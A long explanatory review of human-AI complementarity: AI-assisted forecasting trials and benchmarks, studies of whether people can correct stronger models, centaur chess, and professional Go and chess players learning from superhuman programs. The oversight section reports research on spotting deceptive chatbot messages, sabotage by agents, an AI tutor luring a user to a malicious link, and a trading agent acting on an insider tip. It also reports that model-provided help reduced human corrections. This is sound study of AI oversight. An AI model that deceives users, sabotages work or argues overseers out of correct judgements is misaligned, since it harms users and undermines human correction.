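If two equally accurate forecasters ever disagree, the average of their forecasts will therefore be more accurate than either forecaster. If the second source is better, some mixture of the two beats it only when D is larger than B₁ − B₂, which means the weaker source has to disagree with the stronger one by enough to make up for being less accurate.

### An assistant instructed to forecast badly

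Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial of AI help with forecasting, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, they asked 991 online participants to forecast six numbers that nobody would know until the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of the year. Language models were poor forecasters at the time. Earlier that year, GPT-4 had failed to do significantly better than uninformed guessing in a forecasting tournament.

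Every participant had a chatbot to consult, none of which could search the web. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

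The table gives each group's average error, in units of the spread of errors in the control group.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant cut errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. This was surprising because when the researchers asked both assistants directly, the bad one's forecasts were less accurate on all six questions.

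Part of the result comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price. The median answer in the group with the bad assistant was 100,000 times higher and happened to be much closer to the correct value. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. These figures are plausible but tentative, because the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data.

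Even then, the bad assistant helped a lot. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people deliberate, and that this may matter as much as the quality of its forecasts. But the groups with GPT-4-Turbo also had an assistant that knew more and was willing to give figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial doesn't isolate the cause.

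Better information seems the likelier explanation. Few people know even roughly how many flights there are in a day, and participants could enter any number. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups differed by a factor of up to 1,000 on some questions. An overconfident assistant can prevent enormous errors if its estimates are roughly the right size, even if they are as far off as its flight forecast, which was 46% too high. Thinking harder would not tell people the number of flights. There is also some evidence that thinking differently is not enough. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic decisions without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

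Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the gains were measured against people using a weak one. Schoenegger and colleagues accept that the assistants could in principle have made people's forecasts worse than having no assistant, but they think this unlikely. They also didn't score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as the participants', so the trial supports augmentation but can't be used to test for complementarity.

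### Expert forecasters and AI systems in 2026

AI systems have since caught up with very good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

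Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. Models have an advantage on these because they can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions as well.

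The human forecasts in this comparison were made once, in 2024. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing them with machines that keep improving. The institute had listed this among its own caveats and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

Both sides also had a crowd's forecast to work from. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the price of each market question ten days before their forecasts are due, and a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar amounts to a crowd's forecast of 36%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum user, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and that none was clearly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the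 superforecasters came closest to being clearly better. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, they scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Copying the price would have scored 71. Like the radiologists and fact-checkers, these models evidently made a better source's answers worse by adjusting them.

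Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer race, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, competes with the ten bots that did best on other questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' answers. When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bot team's score is

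100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 corresponds to giving a 57% probability to an event that happened, where the Pros gave it 70%. A score of −0.3 corresponds to giving it 69.8%. The Pros were still ahead in both 2026 tournaments, but the margins could easily be due to chance.

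Individual Pros kept more of a lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first.

The Pros may have used AI to make their forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville, who forecasts and also works with a company that makes a forecasting agent, says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. If the Pros do the same, the Metaculus results compare AI systems with people who have AI help, and those people are barely ahead.

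### Whether people still improve on the best system

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* repeats Good Judgment's position that forecasting should combine superforecasters with AI. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but the way forecasts are scored partly supports it. When two sources are about equally accurate, the average of their forecasts can't score much worse than either and will score better if they disagree.

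Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, but an average of two forecasts still never scores below the midpoint of their separate scores. A plain average of the two teams' summer forecasts could therefore have trailed the Pros by at most 0.13 points, and it would have beaten both teams if they disagreed enough. The spring results suggest that they did disagree. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

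The gain may be small, though. If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score by only 0.0025. Using ten professionals with three days per question is an expensive way to get that improvement.

Combining model forecasts with market prices gives more direct evidence, since a price sums up the judgement of many traders (some of whom presumably use AI). In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that their system was less accurate than the market price, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone, which is complementarity between an AI and a crowd. *ForecastGym* (2026) combined the average forecast of four models with the market price and did not find complementarity.

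| Final forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

By the formula for mixtures, these scores imply that D, the average squared difference between the models' forecasts and the market's, was about 0.035. The models' score was worse than the market's by 0.043, which is more than D, so giving the models any weight would not have improved on the market price. Adding the market's judgement did make the models' forecasts much more accurate.

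Csaszar and colleagues asked AI models and individual managers and investors to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects were still raising money and had launched after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, and 346 managers collectively did the same. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 without using any technology. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of pairs in the right order, while the best human forecaster got about 60% right. No combination of people and AI did better than the best model alone.

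That standard is demanding, because the researchers learned which model was best only after the projects had closed. The sample of thirty projects is also small. But people and models had the same information, so the managers had nothing like what a radiologist learns from talking with the patient. The gap in accuracy was also large, so they had little to add.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) found in a small pilot that a few people improved on the models. Adults recruited in Berkeley, California, worked in groups of three on live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without a language model, and each gave their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the participants who had a model by how they had used it.

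| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model did better than any of the four models alone, and nearly as well as the market. They also scored higher than other users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. People who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

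Overall, however, the 42 people with a model averaged about 0.14, hardly better than people without one and far worse than the models. Ming sorted them after the fact, so the good results can't be credited to how people worked. Those who did well may already have been better forecasters. The pilot also didn't control when people made their forecasts relative to the market, so some may have had newer information than the price reflected.

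In a side experiment in the pilot, another 30 people used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those who would probably have copied an ordinary model scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model, so for them the questions did not make up for the lack of answers. The groups are again small and were sorted afterwards, but the result fits the view that most of the benefit in the 2023 trial came from the information the assistants gave.

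People and models may also be wrong about the same events. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and people's on ForecastBench. Adding the model's forecasts to a recalibrated version of the people's forecasts left the average squared error unchanged at 0.154. This result is hard to interpret because the people's original forecasts had an error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%, which is too odd to be representative of skilled forecasters.

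Schoenegger and colleagues wrote that if forecasting followed the same course as chess, keeping people involved would help only temporarily. By their account, people were much stronger than computers at chess before 1994 and much weaker after 2004, and a person working with a computer could have an advantage only in the decade between. The 2026 results suggest that expert forecasters are somewhere in the middle of such a period and that most other people are past the end of it.

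### Open problems in mathematics and science

An unsolved research problem is new in a stronger sense than a forecasting question, because nobody knows the answer and waiting will not reveal it. In November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and of a more general version of it. On the same day there was news of a separate proof of the general version, found by people without AI.

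We can learn about complementarity from such a result only if we know who chose the problem, who had the decisive idea and who checked the result. Choosing the problem took no special insight here, since the Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous in mathematics. In less famous work, the choice may be a person's most valuable contribution, because somebody has to recognise that a question is worth answering and within reach. It is harder to tell who had the decisive idea, because "working with Claude" could describe a mathematician who planned the whole argument and had the model fill in calculations, or one who typed in the problem and read the answer.

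Research problems differ from forecasts most in how well their answers can be checked. A single forecast of 70% can't be checked even after the event, but other mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, and a computer can verify one written in a formal language. A decipherment can also be checked, because a wrong key to a long message will almost never produce sensible text. A researcher can therefore take ideas from an unreliable model without having to decide how far to trust it. *AI Watchdog* describes studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance under this same condition, when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. But a researcher who asks a model which of ten expensive experiments will work does have to decide how far to trust it, as a forecaster does.

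A correct proof doesn't show that a person and a model reasoned better together than either would have alone. The model might have found the proof without help, or the mathematician might have found it with more time. The human-only proof of the general version is the closest thing to a control group. It suggests that AI was not necessary, but it can't show whether the model made the discovery faster or more likely.

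Failed attempts also tend to go unreported. Suppose 500 mathematicians try an open problem with AI, 500 similar mathematicians try it without AI, and five in each group succeed. Newspapers would report the five breakthroughs made with AI but not the 495 failed attempts. The successes would look like evidence that AI helps, even though the success rate was the same without it.

A trial could settle this by asking researchers to list several open problems they plan to work on, then randomly choosing which ones they may use AI for. The same model should also attempt every problem alone, with the same tools and computing budget, to show whether the researcher was needed. Modest problems that a good researcher can solve in a few weeks would be more informative than famous ones, because almost every attempt at a famous problem would fail in every group. Zhang and colleagues' study of biology tasks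 included a control group and a model working alone, but its participants were novices and its questions had known answers.

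## Can people still correct models that are stronger than they are?

People who supervise AI systems can rarely check an answer the way mathematicians check a proof. They have to judge from the answer or a transcript whether something is wrong. When the model is usually better at the task than they are, their ability to correct it depends on how much they know that the model misses, and on whether an AI's help preserves that knowledge or overwrites it. Two studies from 2026 measured both.

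### How much people still know that models miss

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared online workers with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Their 1,586 questions covered expert knowledge, facts that require a web search, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used 3,957 cases closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. It compared 416 raters, also online workers, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

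| | Xu and colleagues | The safety study |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of about three people | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Correction rate | about 29% | 36.7% |
| Oracle | about 78% | 78.0% |

The accuracies from Xu and colleagues' study are for the 952 questions they kept for testing. Their study better tests whether people can correct a stronger model, because its AI was 19 points ahead of people, while the AI in the safety study was barely ahead.

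Both studies used cases that left room for correction. The safety researchers rejected a test of spotting backdoors in code because a model already scored 95.8% on it, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers. Xu and colleagues left 300 factual questions out of their main analysis because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% right. The opportunity for correction could therefore be much smaller in ordinary work than in either study. The difference between 8.9% and 12.7% doesn't show a trend, because Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than laypeople, while the safety researchers looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes.

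Luck also accounts for some of the opportunity, since about half of the safety cases had only two possible answers. On the yes-or-no questions about deceptive messages, the published figures imply that people were right on only about 28% of Sonnet's errors, while guessing would get 50%. People and Sonnet each scored about 47% on these questions, so either the messages misled both or some of the official answers are debatable.

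The same caution applies to the finding that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). Random mistakes also lower a correlation, but they don't make a second opinion more useful. The lower correlation therefore does not by itself show that a person is a better second opinion than another model, although an oracle did gain more from people.

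Other disagreements are too one-sided to be luck. On the simpler robot instructions, people refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, of which 48 were dangerous and 15 were safe. Sonnet refused only 2 dangerous tasks that people accepted. Refusing every task that either people or Sonnet refused would therefore have been more accurate than following Sonnet alone. People were right about only 20 of the 34 tasks that they refused and Gemini accepted, so the same rule would have improved on Gemini's accuracy by much less.

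### Why confidence does not find the errors

Routing recovered very little of this opportunity. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, about four more right answers out of 952, which could easily be chance. In the safety study, the researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, human-model pairing and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. When they pooled all 3,163 test cases, the best rule for routing between Sonnet and unassisted people was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle.

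Better calibration doesn't necessarily help identify a model's wrong answers. A model that is right on 65 of 100 cases and states 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But that confidence is the same for the 35 wrong answers as for the right ones, and routing cases by confidence requires it to be lower for the wrong ones. The usual recalibration methods make confidence levels more realistic without changing how the cases rank, so the doubtful cases stay the same.

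A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on each task. If it is right on 90% of trivia questions and 50% of deception cases, and states 70% confidence for all of them, it is well calibrated on an equal mixture of the two but underconfident on trivia and overconfident on deception. In the safety study, recalibration reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy to 4 to 9 points across all the datasets combined, but the gap within individual datasets was still 14 to 18 points.

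Even a reliable warning that the AI may be wrong is useful only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI. On the test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7%, and the majority answer from unassisted people scored 35.2%. Most of these questions were hard for everyone. Jain and colleagues got better results with their fact-checker because people were clearly more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

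Confidence was least useful for spotting errors on deception tasks. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception transcripts, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. In the safety study, three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on the deception and robot tasks, but only 3% or 4% on the other tasks. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so a rule that consulted a person only when Sonnet's answers varied would miss these errors, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

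Another approach is to use the content of a question to decide whether a person or the AI should answer it. Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to catch manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at catching suspicious links and sabotage hidden in routine work. They wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model, which decided who should answer each new case. On average, this routing scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and 15 points below the oracle. The patterns, though plausible, did not carry over to a new collection of tasks.

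### Showing people the model's best answers

If routing cannot identify the cases where a person could correct the model, perhaps people can identify them with the model's help. One method is to show people several of the model's most likely answers, with reasons for each, so that its first choice does not look like the only possibility.

Xu and colleagues gave people a list of two answers on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Most of the individual gain came from adopting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the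 time when it was wrong.

The list did no clear harm there, but it did harm in the safety study, even though the researchers had tried to prevent over-reliance by showing three answers in random order and hiding which one the model preferred. The table compares this method and a second one, subtask delegation, with unassisted raters. The whole-number percentages are derived from the published figures.

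| Help | All cases | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correction rate fell by about 15 points with both methods. Routing decisions to people afterwards did not fully reverse this drop, because those people often no longer had the right answer.

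In one case, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then told its manager about the tip. Three unassisted raters correctly judged that its report was not deceptive. Three others, who saw a list containing both possible answers, all judged it deceptive, with less confidence on average than the first three. They did not know that this was the answer Sonnet preferred. Sonnet's reasons for it may have been more convincing than its reasons for the alternative.

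The two studies may disagree because Xu and colleagues used the list only where the AI was unsure. In those cases, people working alone were right on just 19.3% of the AI's errors, so their accuracy could not fall much, and the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The safety cases also included errors that the model made confidently and could presumably support with convincing arguments.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

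Subtask delegation aims to use people only for the parts of a question that the model can't handle. In the version by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

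Delegation suited questions that required linking separate facts, such as identifying a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events. On 20 questions that needed a web search, delegation got 11 right, compared with 9 for unassisted people and 6 for the AI alone. It also beat unassisted people on long stories, but the model kept almost all of those subtasks and did equally well by itself.

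Delegation got 1 of 12 graduate-level science questions right, while unassisted people got 6. The questions required several kinds of expert reasoning at once. The model was sometimes confident about intermediate steps that were wrong, and people never saw those steps as open questions.

Delegation got none of the 17 deception transcripts right. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no cases right, so the final answers probably did not address the question.

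The safety study changed its method so that the model had to explain how each subtask served the overall question. On transcripts of agents that might be secretly committing sabotage, people's accuracy rose from about 61% without help to 72% with it. This avoided the earlier collapse, but Gemini alone also scored 72%. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks beforehand, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing a chain of the model's conclusions, which is a poor way to find out what they would have thought without it.

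### Could something else explain the lost corrections?

The safety study was not a randomised trial. The researchers recruited people for each kind of help separately, so the groups may have differed in skill. The 11 people who judged the 640 robot cases without help averaged about 175 cases each, while the 43 who used subtasks averaged about 45. That extra practice could explain some of the unassisted raters' advantage at spotting dangerous instructions.

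The help was also worse than it needed to be because the assistants had no web search on the two factual datasets. With the list of answers, raters' accuracy fell by 26 points on the dataset of hard-to-find facts. But the lack of search can't explain the whole loss. Across the study, unassisted people corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors, and people with the list corrected about 280. Only about 160 of the 500 corrections came from those two datasets, so losing all of them would not account for the drop of 220. When the researchers weighted all eight datasets equally, the share of errors that individual raters corrected also fell, by 12.6 points with the list and 10.8 with subtasks.

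The raters in both studies were laypeople. Specialists might know more of what a model misses and be harder to talk out of it, though the radiologists who gave up better judgements of their own show that this isn't certain. However, GPT-5-mini, Sonnet and Gemini Flash are all smaller than their developers' best models, and stronger models would probably leave fewer errors to correct.

The loss of corrections is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning raters to each kind of help and giving the assistant the same tools as the comparison model. Meanwhile, a supervisor can record people's own judgements before showing them the model's, or use evidence-only help. In Jain and colleagues' test, evidence-only help did not reduce accuracy where the AI was wrong.

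### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reports that in 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program, called an engine. The "freestyle" tournaments that followed were open to people, engines and mixed teams known as centaurs.

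Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaurs (human-computer teams) consistently finished first in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although engines were already stronger than any person. Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, write that such teams stopped having an advantage in 2004. But a team could consult several engines, so part of its advantage may have come from combining machines. The winner of a tournament is also the best or luckiest team, so its result is weak evidence of how well a typical team performs.

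*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to assess the quality of the moves in those tournaments. Freestyle teams produced half of the performances in the comparison, but 85 of the 100 that most often matched Stockfish's choices. However, their average error was slightly larger than that of engines playing alone.

It is harder to say when the advantage ended. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that a human-computer team generally beat a computer alone in 2008 but was doing so less often. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* said in 2024 that engines had for years been too strong for a person to gain anything by choosing between them. Both accounts place the end after 2008, but neither describes a match or experiment that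 settles the date.

According to an anonymous post in a Lichess forum thread, *ELO rating*, a correspondence world championship that began in 2022, with players using engines, produced 126 draws and no wins. If that is right, the human players made no visible difference. But games between near-perfect players tend to be drawn anyway, so a small human contribution might not show in the results.

The reason for the decline is clearer than the date. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that as an engine improves, a person has fewer chances to correct it but just as many chances to spoil a good move. Suppose a player notices and fixes half of the engine's mistakes, but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. If the engine makes 10 mistakes in 100 moves, the player fixes 5 and introduces about 2. If it makes only 1, the player fixes half a mistake on average and still introduces about 2.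 The player's skill is the same in both cases, but interfering stops being worthwhile once the engine's error rate falls below about 4%. The same arithmetic applies to someone reviewing an AI's answers.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated chess teams to test what happens as the gap in strength between partners grows. One partner was Maia, a network that imitates strong amateur players, and the other was Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a manager chose between their moves. With partners of similar strength, the better one alone won 40% of the available points against a fixed opponent. With a strong engine as manager, the team won 48%, and letting the manager look much further ahead added only about two percentage points. A manager trained only to learn which partner did better in which positions reached 54%, so knowing when to rely on each partner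 helped more than chess skill did.

Both managers still produced a gain with a somewhat stronger Leela, but neither did with the two strongest versions. Using Maia's moves at a few critical moments could still have improved on Leela's play, but neither manager could tell when to use them. An oracle could, but it had information about how the opponent would reply, which no real player has.

Some people found a new role. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments, the last being those where people choose and tune the engines but do not pick the moves. Once engines entered, success was predicted by skill at working with engines and no longer by skill at ordinary chess. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. This shows that some people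 contributed more than others, but not that a team could beat the best engine playing alone. The new role was not permanent either. According to Marginal Revolution, a program now chooses which engine to follow.

### Where chess is a poor guide

This history could mean that people can correct models only while the models make enough mistakes. The small gains from routing and the arithmetic of interference both support this reading, at least where the person and the model have the same evidence and the same definition of success. Chess is the clearest case, because the whole board is visible to both players, the rules define winning, and an engine can practise against itself for millions of games.

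Open-ended judgement isn't scored the way chess is, so models may take longer to become nearly free of errors. But people also get less feedback, which makes it harder for them to learn which errors to look for. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that people's contribution shifts to setting goals, choosing tools, handling exceptions and governing the system. This is reasonable but has little evidence behind it so far. Of the 84 chess studies they mapped, only seven examined whether people and AI did better together, and none of those involved a language model.

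The other reading is that people can keep correcting models as they get stronger, wherever people have information the models lack. A homeowner may know that the old box a robot is about to throw away contains family letters. Greater intelligence would not reveal this to the robot, but the homeowner could tell it in a sentence. Information of this kind gives people a lasting advantage only if it is private, too much work to write down, or something nobody thinks to mention until the model is about to make a mistake.

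A person's values are harder to give to a model, but other people do not automatically know them either. For one dataset in the safety study, raters judged which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters did not know the user and had not seen the earlier conversation. The user would have known the answer because it was their own preference.

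People have authority over their own values, which gives them a lasting role in choosing what an AI should aim for but helps them much less in checking its facts. A patient can decide whether a longer life is worth a particular side effect, but knowing what they want will not help them notice if the AI has underestimated the chance of that side effect.

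## Do people reason better afterwards, without the AI?

Checking an AI's facts takes skill, and working with an AI could build or erode that skill. People's scores while using the AI can't show which is happening. The consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues, for example, did much better with ChatGPT but gained no lasting knowledge. To find out, researchers have to test people without the AI, ideally against a comparison group that practised without it.

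### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The best evidence that experts can learn from a stronger AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs had appeared by 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals study with these programs between games but may not consult them during play, so each game tests how well they play without the AI.

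To measure a move's quality, the researchers had KataGo, a later superhuman program, choose its best move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the player's score was 100 minus the difference. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97. The analysis covered the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

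To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 8 scored 52, and one whose first came at move 15 scored 45. This score tends to fall over the years because every game adds to the stock of known sequences, but it jumped after the superhuman programs arrived.

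Novel moves, those that took the game off known paths, also improved. Before 2016, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. These are small changes in the chance of winning, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so they can add up.

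Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They dropped the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21. It rose too for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best move. To test whether the novelty came from the programs, the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record, as if someone had played them before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

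These checks don't exclude every kind of copying, since a player could have memorised a move that a different program recommended, or a local pattern that suits many positions. But recognising where a pattern applies on an unfamiliar board is a large part of skill at Go, so this would still count as learning. The study has no comparison group, since every professional lived through 2016, but a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years is hard to explain without the programs. The data don't include how each player trained, so the study can't show which ways of studying with the programs worked.

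### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

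As AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, which picks out a pattern in those numbers. AlphaZero also calculates a best line of play and several weaker ones. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its absolute values) that satisfied

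v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's list at step t of the best line and z⁻ₜ is its list at the same step of a weaker one. The pattern must therefore be at least as strong throughout the good plan as in the alternative. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is the other way round. Keeping v small sets most of its entries to zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

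This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. To check whether each concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

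Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, usually four per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts by themselves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
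|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage, which goes against what chess players normally learn. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

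Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair given that only four grandmasters took part. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think this less likely in players who routinely look for them. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because a 2023 preprint of the study reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose a different one.

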